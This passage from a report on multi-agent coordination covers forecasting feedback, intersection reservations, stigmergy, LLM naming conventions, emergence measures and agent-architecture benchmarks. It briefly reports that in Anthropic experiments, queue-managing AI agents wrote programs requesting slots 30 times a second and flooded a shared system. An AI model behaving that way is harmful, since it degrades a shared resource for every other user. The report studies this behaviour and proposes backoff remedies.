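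### When retraining settles down

A hospital rarely knows R in advance, so its forecaster has to learn from the attendance that follows each forecast. This learning may never reach the fixed point. Suppose one fleet's response is R(f) = 9 − 0.5f, so each extra robot in the forecast lowers average attendance by half a robot. A second fleet responds more strongly, with R(f) = 15 − 1.5f, limited to between 0 and 12. Both have a fixed point at 6. The table starts each fleet from a forecast of 4 and uses the resulting average attendance as the next forecast. The last column is for a more cautious forecaster, which moves only halfway from the old forecast to the latest attendance.

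| Forecast | Mild response | Strong response | Strong response, half steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5.88 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 12 | 6.03 |
| 5 | 5.88 | 0 | 5.99 |
| 6 | 6.06 | 12 | 6.00 |

The error halves each time with the mild response, but with the strong response it grows until the whole fleet is switching ends, even though a correct forecast exists.

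Perdomo and colleagues generalise this to machine-learning models. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In repeated retraining, the operator deploys a model, collects the data that result, fits the next model to those data and repeats. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

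ε < γ / β

Here ε, the sensitivity of the data, is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model. γ describes how sharply the prediction error curves upwards away from the best fit, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change as the data or the model changes. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1 when the condition holds.

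For forecasts of a single number scored by squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1, meaning that raising the forecast by one robot must change attendance by less than one robot. The mild response has ε = 0.5 and the strong response has ε = 1.5, which is why only the results in the first column settle without smaller steps.

For each assumption, Perdomo and colleagues also construct a case where retraining fails without it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, likewise gives no guarantee of convergence unless all the assumptions hold. Retraining may still converge when one does not, but the operator can't rely on it. A hospital could estimate its own ε by publishing slightly different forecasts on similar days and counting the arrivals.

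Half steps work because they average the latest outcome with earlier ones. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, study a related method that retrains on data collected under several earlier models. They prove that it converges for a broader class of problems than ordinary retraining, and it converged faster in their tests. All this assumes that the same forecast always produces the same response. If a new wing opens, the fixed point may move. A later section covers such changes.

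### From announced plans to reserved slots

Forecasting takes less guesswork if agents announce their plans. *Reducing Waiting Times at Charging Stations with Adaptive Electric Vehicle Route Planning* (Schoenberg and Dressler, 2021) proposes a central database to which electric cars send their planned charging stops. The database sends back expected waiting times, so each car can plan around the others. In simulations, this cut average waits by up to 97%, and it reduced them substantially even when only some cars took part.

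Announced plans do not bind anyone. *Coordinated Charging Station Search in Stochastic Environments* (2022) points out that a driver who knows where another is heading may get there first, which hurts drivers who began searching earlier. The paper proposes a collaborative version in which agents shorten their own searches without compromising those of others. A reservation rule addresses the problem by giving the slot to whoever reserved it, regardless of who arrives first.

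*A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) replaces traffic lights with reservations of space and time. Each self-driving vehicle makes its own decisions on the open road but must have a reservation from an intersection manager before it crosses.

1. The approaching vehicle sends its expected arrival time and speed, its size, and how quickly it can accelerate and brake.
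2. The manager treats the intersection as a grid of tiles. It simulates the vehicle's path and works out which tiles the vehicle would occupy at each moment, with a safety margin.
3. If another vehicle has reserved one of those tiles for the same moment, the manager may simulate the crossing again at a steady speed instead of with acceleration. If that fails too, it rejects the request, and the vehicle slows down and tries again.
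4. If the path is clear, the manager reserves the tiles and sends the vehicle instructions for crossing.

The simulated path is a forecast, and the reservation requires the vehicle to follow it, so the manager doesn't have to guess how vehicles will respond.

Dresner and Stone measured delay, the extra travel time caused by the intersection. In simulations with three lanes in each direction, average delay with reservations rose to only 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic. They reported that reservations cut delay roughly a hundredfold compared with traffic lights. In an earlier test with one lane in each direction, the heaviest traffic exceeded the capacity of lights at all three cycle lengths they tried, while reservations added less than a tenth of a second to the average journey.

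*A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) notes that these gains apply to balanced traffic in which every vehicle is autonomous. Human drivers can't make reservations, so Dresner and Stone also tested a version that gives them a green light one lane at a time. In light traffic with 5% human drivers, the human drivers waited longer than they would have at ordinary traffic lights.

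Reservations can also go to agents that can't use them. In an early version, cars at the back of a lane sometimes booked space that the car in front needed, so the whole lane couldn't move. Now, after the manager rejects a request, it also rejects any from farther back in that lane until it grants a request from the lane. Robots queueing in a narrow hospital corridor would need a similar rule.

A central manager is not always worthwhile. A follow-up study, *An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that vehicles communicating directly could get many of the same benefits in low to moderate traffic, without special equipment at the intersection.

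### Shared models in robot teams

Recent systems use richer shared models. *DeepFleet* (2025) describes models trained on the movements of hundreds of thousands of robots in Amazon warehouses and meant to support coordination and planning. The two most promising of the four designs it compares update each robot's state separately and represent local interactions between robots. The comparison measures how well the models predict, so it doesn't show how much time a fleet would save by acting on the predictions.

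A digital twin is a software copy of a physical system, kept up to date with reports from the real one. In *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use one to coordinate robot arms, each with its own language model. At each step, an arm chooses an action and reports it to the twin. The report lists the objects and places the arm needs to itself, any arms that must act with it, and any conditions that must hold, such as an open cabinet door. The twin applies fixed rules to find a set of compatible actions and sends the other arms a command to stop or wait, but it doesn't choose new actions for them.

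The researchers compared this system, LDT-Coord, with two systems in which the arms discuss their plans, one in which a central language model decides for every arm, and a conventional scheduler without a language model.

| Method | Success rate | Data sent per trial |
|---|---|---|
| LDT-Coord | 64.0% | 43 bytes |
| Discussion (RoCo) | 58.0% | 3,147 bytes |
| Discussion (AutoGen) | 70.0% | 3,911 bytes |
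| Central language model | 66.7% | 113 bytes |
| Conventional scheduler | 73.3% | 84 bytes |

LDT-Coord needed far less communication than discussion did, but the conventional scheduler succeeded most often and sent only about twice as much data as LDT-Coord. LDT-Coord was more useful when the arms' models differed widely in ability, succeeding 66.7% of the time while the discussion systems fell to 52.6% and 56.7%. Removing its conflict rules barely affected the success rate but increased attempted collisions by about 30%. All the language models were very small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so more capable ones might gain more from discussion.

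This twin contains the arms' current intentions and makes no forecast. It can stop two arms from reaching for the same object, but to predict a hospital queue an hour ahead, it would need a predictive model or plans that extend further ahead.

### One model or several

Robots that share a forecast can make consistent plans, and operators have only one model to correct. If the forecast leaves out the extra deliveries on Mondays, fixing it once improves the decisions of all twenty robots.

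Separate forecasters may also react to one another's corrections. Suppose two contractors each have their own forecaster, and eight robots go to the north docks instead of six. Each forecaster corrects the whole error by sending two robots south, which leaves only four in the north. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) proves that when several decision-makers predict the same outcome, their predictions can settle at a stable and optimal point under some conditions, but can become unstable or even chaotic when the forecasters make updates that are too large.

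The case for several models is that their errors may partly cancel out. If n unbiased forecasts each have an error with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If four forecasts of a waiting time are independent and each has a standard deviation of 8 minutes, their average has a standard deviation of 4 minutes. If the correlation between each pair is 0.75, the average has a standard deviation of 7.2 minutes, barely better than one forecast. Forecasts from four models trained on the same hospital records are likely to be closer to this correlated case, so adding models helps little unless they use different data or methods.

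A single error can make many agents fail together if they share data, a forecast, a rule or an underlying model. This is called a correlated failure. For example, Dresner and Stone simulated a vehicle breaking down inside a busy six-lane intersection where every vehicle was autonomous. The vehicles ignored what looked like imminent collisions, because the intersection manager routinely scheduled near misses. When the manager took no action, an average of 90.9 vehicles crashed. The average fell to 3.23 when the manager immediately stopped granting reservations, and to 1.77 when it also warned every vehicle to watch for obstacles.

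These figures assume that the manager learns of the first crash at once. When delays were short, each second of delay had about the same effect as 20% of vehicles missing the warning. A hospital can rely less on quick detection by letting robots check for obstacles and occupied docks with their own cameras, whatever the forecast. It can also give each forecast an expiry time, after which robots choose between the north and south docks at random until a new forecast arrives.

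## Letting coordination emerge from interaction

Robots that choose docks at random whenever a forecast expires avoid the worst crowding, but they never improve. They might do better by reacting to one another, whether by following marks left by earlier robots, learning from how long they have waited, or settling into a habit the whole fleet shares. The designer doesn't write a timetable but still chooses how each robot reacts, and that choice largely determines whether the robots coordinate at all.

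### Marks that fade

Stigmergy is indirect coordination through changes that agents make to their surroundings. The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term in 1959 to explain how termites build nests without a plan. Each termite deposits scented material, and the scent attracts more deposits. Ants find short routes to food in a similar way, by laying scent trails and tending to follow the stronger ones.

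In the 1990s, Marco Dorigo and colleagues turned the ants' behaviour into an algorithm called ant colony optimisation. Simulated ants update the mark on each stretch of route as follows:

τ ← (1 − ρ) × τ + Σ Δτ

Here τ is the strength of the mark, ρ is the share that evaporates at each step, and Σ Δτ is the total newly deposited. In a common version, an ant that completed a route of length L deposits Q / L on every stretch of it, where Q is a constant, so shorter routes get stronger marks. Ants are more likely to choose stretches with stronger marks, which reinforces good routes.

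Suppose the hospital has two corridors to the docks, and the board keeps a mark for each. Robots using corridor A add 10 units a minute, so its mark settles at 10 / ρ, where evaporation removes as much as the robots add. Then a broken bed blocks corridor A. Robots that try it have to turn back, so all the deposits now go to corridor B, which had no mark. After t minutes the marks are:

A = (10 / ρ) × (1 − ρ)^t

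B = (10 / ρ) × (1 − (1 − ρ)^t)

B's mark overtakes A's once (1 − ρ)^t falls below one half. Faster evaporation makes this happen sooner, but it also makes the marks less reliable in normal conditions, because they then depend on only the last few minutes of traffic. If deposits vary independently from minute to minute, the relative variation in a settled mark is √(ρ / (2 − ρ)) times the relative variation in a single minute's deposits.

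| Evaporation per minute | Minutes until B's mark is stronger | Share of random variation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 58% |
| 10% | 7 | 23% |
| 1% | 69 | 7% |

A hospital whose corridors often close therefore needs faster evaporation than one where they rarely do.

Marks that attract robots work well in corridors with room to spare, but they would make robots crowd around a popular dock. A robot that has queued at a dock could instead leave a mark that repels others, with a strength equal to its wait. The other robots should then choose a dock at random, with better odds for docks with weaker marks. If they all went to the dock with the weakest mark, they would move back and forth together between the north and south docks, like the fleet that shared a forecast.

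### Pressure fields for LLM agents

Rodriguez (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, applies stigmergy to LLM agents that improve a shared piece of work, such as a schedule. Software divides the work into regions and gives each one a pressure, which is a weighted sum of its measurable faults. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Every region has a fitness score, which rises when an agent improves the region. The score decays each cycle to f × e^(−λ), where λ sets the speed of decay.
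2. Agents propose changes to regions with high pressure. They see only the region concerned and don't exchange messages.
3. The software tests each proposal on a separate copy of the work. It applies the best proposals that reduce pressure and don't conflict.
4. The changed regions gain fitness, and agents leave them alone for a short time.

Decay acts like evaporation, sending agents back to regions that seemed finished. If decay is too fast, agents keep redoing good work, but if it is too slow, they may never reconsider an early arrangement that is only adequate.

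Local improvements add up only if they do little harm elsewhere. Suppose there are n regions, and a change lowers the pressure of one by δ and raises the pressure of each of the others by at most ε. Total pressure is then certain to fall if

δ > (n − 1) × ε

A charging timetable can break this condition. If each half-hour slot is a region, its pressure might be the number of robots booked beyond the four docks. Moving a robot from a slot with six bookings to one with four lowers the first slot's pressure by one and raises the second's by one. An agent that saw only the first slot would count the move as progress.

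Rodriguez used small language models to test the method on scheduling meetings in shared rooms. One comparison system had agents discuss the schedule, and another had a controller that always worked on the time block with the highest pressure. The table shows how often each method solved the problem.

| Difficulty | Pressure field | Conversation | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86.7% | 33.3% | 4.4% |
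| Medium | 43.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard | 15.6% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 48.5% | 11.1% | 1.5% |

The controller did badly largely because Rodriguez's design sent it back to the same difficult block after a failed change. In two-thirds of its runs, it never made a successful change. A rule to try another block after a few failures might have fixed this.

The number of agents also made little difference. On easy problems, one agent using the pressure field solved 83.3%, the same as four agents. The advantage therefore probably came from testing several changes at once and rejecting bad ones, which a central system could also do. Without decay, the system solved 26 of 30 easy problems instead of 29, a difference that could be due to chance.

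### Learning while others learn

Robots can also learn where to charge from experience. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, a robot keeps an estimate Q(a) of the value of each action a, and updates it after receiving a reward r:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α × (r − Q(a))

The learning rate α works much like the evaporation rate, since a high value makes the robot forget old experience faster.

Suppose one dock is free at each end of the hospital, and robots 7 and 12 both need a charge. A robot gets a reward of 1 if it has a dock to itself and 0 if both choose the same one. If robot 12 goes north 90% of the time, robot 7's expected reward is 0.1 for going north and 0.9 for going south, so it gradually learns to go south. But robot 12 is learning too. If it now goes north only 20% of the time, robot 7's expected rewards become 0.8 and 0.2. Robot 7's experience is now misleading, although the building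 and the docks haven't changed.

For each learner, the probabilities of an action's consequences therefore change as the other agents change their behaviour. The standard proofs that such learning succeeds assume that these probabilities are fixed.

A common remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. The robots first train in a simulator, where a program called a critic receives the whole situation s and every robot's action, and learns the value of the joint action, Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ). Each robot also has its own policy, which chooses actions using only what that robot will be able to observe in the hospital. The critic helps train these policies, and engineers remove it before the robots start work.

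The critic has a steadier target because its input includes what robot 12 did. Two robots going north always clash, even if robot 12 changes how often it goes there. The critic can also separate one robot's contribution from the group's result. Suppose robots 7 and 12 both go north and one has to wait 30 minutes. The critic can estimate that nobody would have waited if robot 7 had gone south while robot 12 still went north. Without this comparison, a robot in a fleet of twenty would have to learn from the fleet's total waiting time, including waits it had no part in.

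But robot 12 would also choose south based on the same comparison. If the two robots have identical policies and observations, both may switch and clash again. Designers can prevent this by including each robot's number among its observations, so that training can produce a rule such as "even numbers go south".

The trained policies suit the partners and conditions in the simulator and may work badly with unfamiliar partners, as a later section explains. *Emergence and Stability of Social Conventions in Conflict Situations* studies learners that must repeat an encounter until they resolve a conflict. The learners develop conventions for resolving it, but the stability and efficiency of these conventions depend on the agents' payoffs.

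### Laws written in advance and conventions formed in use

The hospital could also have written "even numbers go south" as a rule before buying any robots. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) study such rules, using mobile robots as an example. A social law forbids certain actions so that agents built by different programmers can work in the same place. A useful law must still let every agent achieve its goals. "Keep right in corridors" meets this requirement, but "never enter a corridor" does not, because it prevents deliveries as well as collisions.

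Several laws may be useful, and some restrict agents more than others. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) recommend the useful law with the fewest constraints, because it leaves agents the most freedom to adapt when their abilities or goals change. A rule to keep right and a rule that gives every robot a fixed route might both prevent collisions, but only the rule to keep right lets a robot take a new route when a ward moves.

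In *On the emergence of social conventions* (1997), Shoham and Tennenholtz consider agents that start without a law and repeatedly meet one another. Under their "highest cumulative reward" rule, an agent switches to another action if that action has given it a higher total payoff over a recent period than its current one. For example, suppose a robot scores +1 for passing another robot smoothly and −1 for getting stuck. If keeping left has recently given it two smooth passes and three blockages (a total of −1), and keeping right has given it one smooth pass (+1), it switches to the right. As more robots do the same, the rest score higher by keeping right.

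A law works from the first encounter, and engineers can check it before the robots start, but someone has to foresee the situations it must cover. Agents can form a convention where nobody wrote a rule, but they have to get in one another's way while it forms. The designer also may not know which side of the corridor the robots will choose, since either would work.

### How LLM agents agree on a name

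*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether LLM agents form conventions. In each interaction, two randomly paired agents each chose one of ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five interactions. The instructions described a game with one partner, so agents did not know that they belonged to a population of 24.

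Populations of all four models tested settled on a single name. Three did so within about 15 rounds, and the older Llama 2 took longer. In further tests, Llama 3 populations reached agreement with as many as 200 agents or 26 possible names.

Some names won much more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference at first. With only the letters Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents initially chose M 50.8% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from an even split. But all 40 populations settled on M. The bias came from how the agents used their memories, so testing them before they interacted could not have revealed it. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, an agent chose M 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped in its memory, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

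The researchers then started populations in full agreement and added committed agents that always used the other name. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn the convention, and their share of the population. The "stronger" name is the one populations tended to choose when they started without a convention.

| Model | Population | To overturn the stronger name | To overturn the weaker name |
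|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents, while Llama 2 populations kept the stronger name until the committed agents were a majority. The low figures for Llama 3 may partly reflect a shorter memory, since its agents remembered only three interactions in this test, and an agent with a short memory soon forgets the old convention.

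Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, question whether these conventions are emergent. They showed the game's instructions to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game and its best strategy, which is to repeat a successful choice. The models may therefore be reproducing research in their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also argue that the game's update rule favours names that have already succeeded, which makes agreement unsurprising.

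Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models they questioned all believed they had a single partner. If agents stuck to their first success, different pairs would settle on different names and the population would never agree. A memorised ending also can't explain why committed agents could change the result.

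The reply makes a good case that the models were not following a memorised script. But the models may still have learned in training to repeat successes and copy their partner after failures, and those habits could lead to agreement. For the hospital, the source of the habits matters mainly if its robots face a problem unlike anything in their training.

### Predicting what a population will do

Larger populations can be more predictable than smaller ones. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how likely models were to choose each of two words for every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate populations of different sizes. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o populations that chose the favourite rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the population grew. A few early matches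 could decide the result in small populations, but such chance effects tended to cancel out in large ones.

The population size needed to make the result certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For one pair of words, Llama agents individually preferred one, but populations of six or more tended to choose the other. A test with three robots might therefore wrongly predict which convention a fleet of twenty would adopt.

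Coordination also depends on which agents interact. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus (2026)*, LLM agents interacted only with their neighbours in a network. After about 200 rounds, half of the runs had three or fewer conventions left, but only a minority reached a single convention within 400 rounds. Robots that rarely leave their own wing could likewise develop habits that differ between wings and conflict in the connecting corridor.

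Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, show how to predict a group's behavior from measurements of its agents. They simulated networks of 1,000 agents deciding whether to share a political post, and told each agent how many of the accounts it followed had already shared it. When two of ten accounts had shared a post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, which is the same fraction, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

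Predictions based on the fraction alone often misjudged when a post would spread, but those that also used the number of accounts closely matched the full simulations, including the point at which a post suddenly took off. All the agents used one small model and had no memory of earlier decisions, so agents with long histories would be harder to measure. For the hospital, the lesson is to test how a robot reacts to the number of other robots it will actually meet.

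### Has coordination emerged or only coincided?

Robots may arrive at the docks at different times because they are avoiding one another or because their wards have different mealtimes. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looks for evidence of coordination by examining how a group's behaviour predicts its future.

The test uses mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures in bits how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Suppose a jam occurs whenever robots 7 and 12 go to the same end of the hospital, and each independently has an equal chance of choosing either end. Knowing where one robot went gives 0 bits about whether there will be a jam, but knowing where both went gives 1 bit, which is enough to predict it with certainty. Synergy is information available only from the parts together. If either robot's choice alone were enough to predict the jam,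 the information would be redundant.

One of Riedl's measures compares how well the group's present state predicts its next state with how well the individual agents predict it:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

V is the state of the group and Xₖ is the behaviour of agent k. A positive S means the group as a whole carries more information about its future than the sum of what its members carry separately. Redundant information counts once for every agent that has it, so S can be negative even when there is some synergy.

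Synergy can appear even when agents don't react to one another, since two robots tossing coins would produce the same pattern of jams. Riedl therefore compared the results with baselines that had no coordination and with shuffled records. One shuffle mixed up which agent did what, which removed any stable roles. Another shifted agents' records in time, which kept each agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the others. If the real records score no higher than the shuffled ones, the agents may only be following similar rhythms.

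Riedl applied the test to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent proposed a number, and the total had to match a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Agents that all react alike will overshoot. If the target is 500 and all ten guess 60, the total is 100 too high, and if they all then drop to 40, it is 100 too low. To succeed, some agents have to change their guesses more than others.

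Each of three prompts went to 200 groups. The first gave only the rules, the second also gave each agent a personality and background, and the third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. Pooled across groups, the results showed synergy with all three prompts. Personalities made agents' behaviour more distinct, and the added instruction made it even more so. The guesses of three agents, taken together, helped to predict the group's next error only when the prompt included that instruction.

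Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both tended to do better. Riedl attributes this to agents needing to pursue the same goal while contributing different things. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the test at the usual 5% threshold, which is no more than chance would produce. The method can therefore compare designs over hundreds of runs, but it can't reliably show whether a single group is coordinating in a single run.

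*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This is stricter than the definition used by Flint Ashery and colleagues, who require only that local interactions produce order across a population without central control. Once every agent uses the name M, the rest can be predicted from any one of them, so the information is redundant rather than synergistic, even though the convention arose without a central rule.

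For an engineer, a direct experiment may be more useful than either definition. The engineer can delay robot 7's charging by half an hour and see whether the other robots adjust. If they do, they are responding to it in some way. If nothing changes, the earlier order may have been a coincidence. The naming game provided this kind of evidence when committing a few agents to one name changed the behaviour of the rest.

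### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic's August 2026 experiments included a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. In one version, 45 agents received the same instructions and shared a forum. They could search wherever they liked, and they reviewed one another's findings before a separate agent decided which were new and valid. In the other, independent agents searched locations the researchers had assigned.

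| | Agents with a forum | Pre-assigned agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

Both groups used Claude Mythos Preview. The group with the forum appears to have been three times as efficient, but about half of its findings were outside the core directories assigned to the other agents. Within those directories, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. The forum group's main advantage was therefore its freedom to look where flaws were easier to find.

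Its agents also built their own tools and specialised in different types of flaw, without anyone assigning them roles. The comparison didn't include a group with the same freedom but no forum, so it doesn't show how much the forum contributed. The larger group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the pre-assigned agents found. A team that needs thorough coverage could let most agents search freely and assign a few to areas that the others neglect.

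Searching for flaws suits loosely coordinated agents because an agent that misses one doesn't damage another's work. Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game, which required them to combine their code. Some groups formed their own teams, some had prescribed roles, and some had a chief executive that assigned the work. These arrangements made little difference, and all the games were bad.

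The choice of model made more difference to how agents worked together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents often worked on the same files but abandoned many conflicting changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes.

### When similar agents make the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started at the same time. Each needed a different name for its branch, a separate line of work on the code, but 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop", so their names clashed. The same tendency to choose alike would have helped if the agents had needed to agree on a name without communicating.

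More options may not help if agents rank them the same way. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, a program that draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although they could have used messages to avoid overlap, they chose similar projects and ran into similar problems. Similar agents can also converge on high prices, which a later section covers.

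The effect was worse when agents competed for a limited resource. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity, and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Asking more often may help one agent get ahead, but when all of them do it, none gains an advantage and the system has to handle the extra requests.

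Simple rules can make identical agents behave differently. Adding an agent's number to its branch name prevents duplicate names. For the queue, each agent could wait a random time of up to one second after its first refusal, and double that limit after each further refusal. An agent that kept being refused would then make about eleven requests in ten minutes, compared with 18,000 if it asked 30 times a second.

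## Choosing an approach for a given task

A random delay works without any messages, while a dispatcher needs every robot's battery level. To choose between them, a designer has to know how much worse agents perform when they don't share information. Theorists have studied this for agents with a common objective, and recent experiments have compared ways of organising LLM agents on the same tasks.

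### Planning with separate views

The usual model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has five parts:

- the possible states of the world, such as which docks are busy and how full each battery is
- the actions open to each agent
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and what all the agents do
- the observations each agent may receive, which can reveal only part of the state
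- a reward that depends on all the agents' actions and that they all share

A plan gives each agent an action for every sequence of observations it might receive. A designer can work out the whole plan in advance, but once the agents start, each can act only on its own observations.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that deciding whether any plan can reach a given total reward is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. This means it is among the hardest problems whose proposed answers a computer can check in exponential time. No method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2^(2^n) instead of 2^n. For n = 5, that is about 4.3 billion instead of 32.

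The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. Each agent learns the position of one square on a huge grid and names a tile for it, without knowing the other agent's square. The team loses a point if the agents name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that don't fit together for neighbouring squares. To be sure of losing no points, both agents must follow the same valid tiling of the entire grid, and deciding whether one exists is NEXP-complete.

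If robots 7 and 12 can't communicate, robot 7's best action after seeing a queue depends on what robot 12 will do, which depends on observations robot 7 can't see. The designer therefore can't decide what a robot should do in one situation without considering all the other choices.

If messages take no time or resources to send, agents lose nothing by sharing every observation. When they do, the team's problem becomes an ordinary single-agent one. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) shows how the difficulty of the team's problem depends on what agents can observe and communicate.

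| What the agents observe | Messages impossible or costly | Messages free and instant |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
| The agents see the whole state only between them | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Part of the state is hidden from all of them | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Known methods for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time. The P-complete problems here can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states, but that can still take too long when there are many states. For example, twenty robots, each with ten possible battery levels, have 10^20 combined states.

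Real communication falls between the two columns of the table. Messages take time, use tokens and get lost, and LLM agents often read them late. When each message carries a penalty, planning is as hard in the worst case as it is with no messages, because the agents must also decide when a message is worth sending.

Designers can make the problem easier by giving it more structure. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*, split it into problems that each agent solves alone between exchanges of messages. Designers can also divide the work so that no agent's actions affect another agent's part of the world or what that agent observes. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that this reduces the middle case without messages from NEXP-complete to NP-complete. NP-complete problems can still be hard, but a computer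 can check a proposed answer quickly.

Partial contact can be nearly as good as full contact. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) models agents that pool their observations on a blackboard when they are in contact and otherwise rely on their own memories. An agent's position and actions can determine whether it is in contact. The table shows the highest average reward that any plan can achieve. The units differ between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

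| Task | Steps | No contact | Partial contact | Full contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which burning house to fight | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Pushing boxes | 5 | 107.7 | 109.1 | 109.1 |
| Evacuating patients by air and sea | 6 | 3.18 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Evacuating patients by air and sea | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |
| Opening the right door from unreliable clues | 10 | 15.2 | 34.7 | 60.5 |

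The value of contact between agents depends heavily on the task, and even on how far ahead the agents must plan. Contact made almost no difference to the firefighters. In the evacuation, it barely changed the reward over six steps but nearly doubled it over seven. In the door puzzle, partial contact recovered less than half of what the agents lost by having none. Although these problems are very small, the search for a partial-contact plan over eight steps of the evacuation ran out of memory at 16 GB.

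### One agent or several: 260 configurations

LLM agents don't compute optimal plans, so their designers need experiments too. Fair comparisons are difficult because a new arrangement often also gives the agents more information. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) kept the model, tools, prompt template and maximum reply length the same for five arrangements that forecast 100 real events. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no significant difference between any two arrangements. A real difference may exist, but 100 events were too few to establish it.

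Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much larger comparison with 260 configurations, each combining a model, one of six benchmarks and one of five architectures:

- a single agent
- three independent agents, whose answers a program joined together without comparing them
- a centralised group, in which an orchestrator directed three subagents for up to five rounds
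- a decentralised group of three peers that debated for three rounds
- a hybrid with an orchestrator and some direct discussion between subagents

All five had the same tools, task prompts and total reasoning budget, so a group couldn't do better just by using more reasoning. The table shows the single agent's average score on five of the benchmarks and how far above or below it each type of group scored.

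| Benchmark | Single agent | Orchestrator | Peers | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web navigation | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, a single agent scored 34.4%. Independent agents did 1.7% better, and groups with an orchestrator did 19.2% worse.

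The best results came on financial questions, which divide naturally, so one subagent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third examines operations. The worst came on crafting an item, which takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. An orchestrator gave one subagent the recipe and another the inventory, which all of them could already see, so only the third had useful work. On web navigation, the peers probably did best because they could explore several routes at once and compare what they found.

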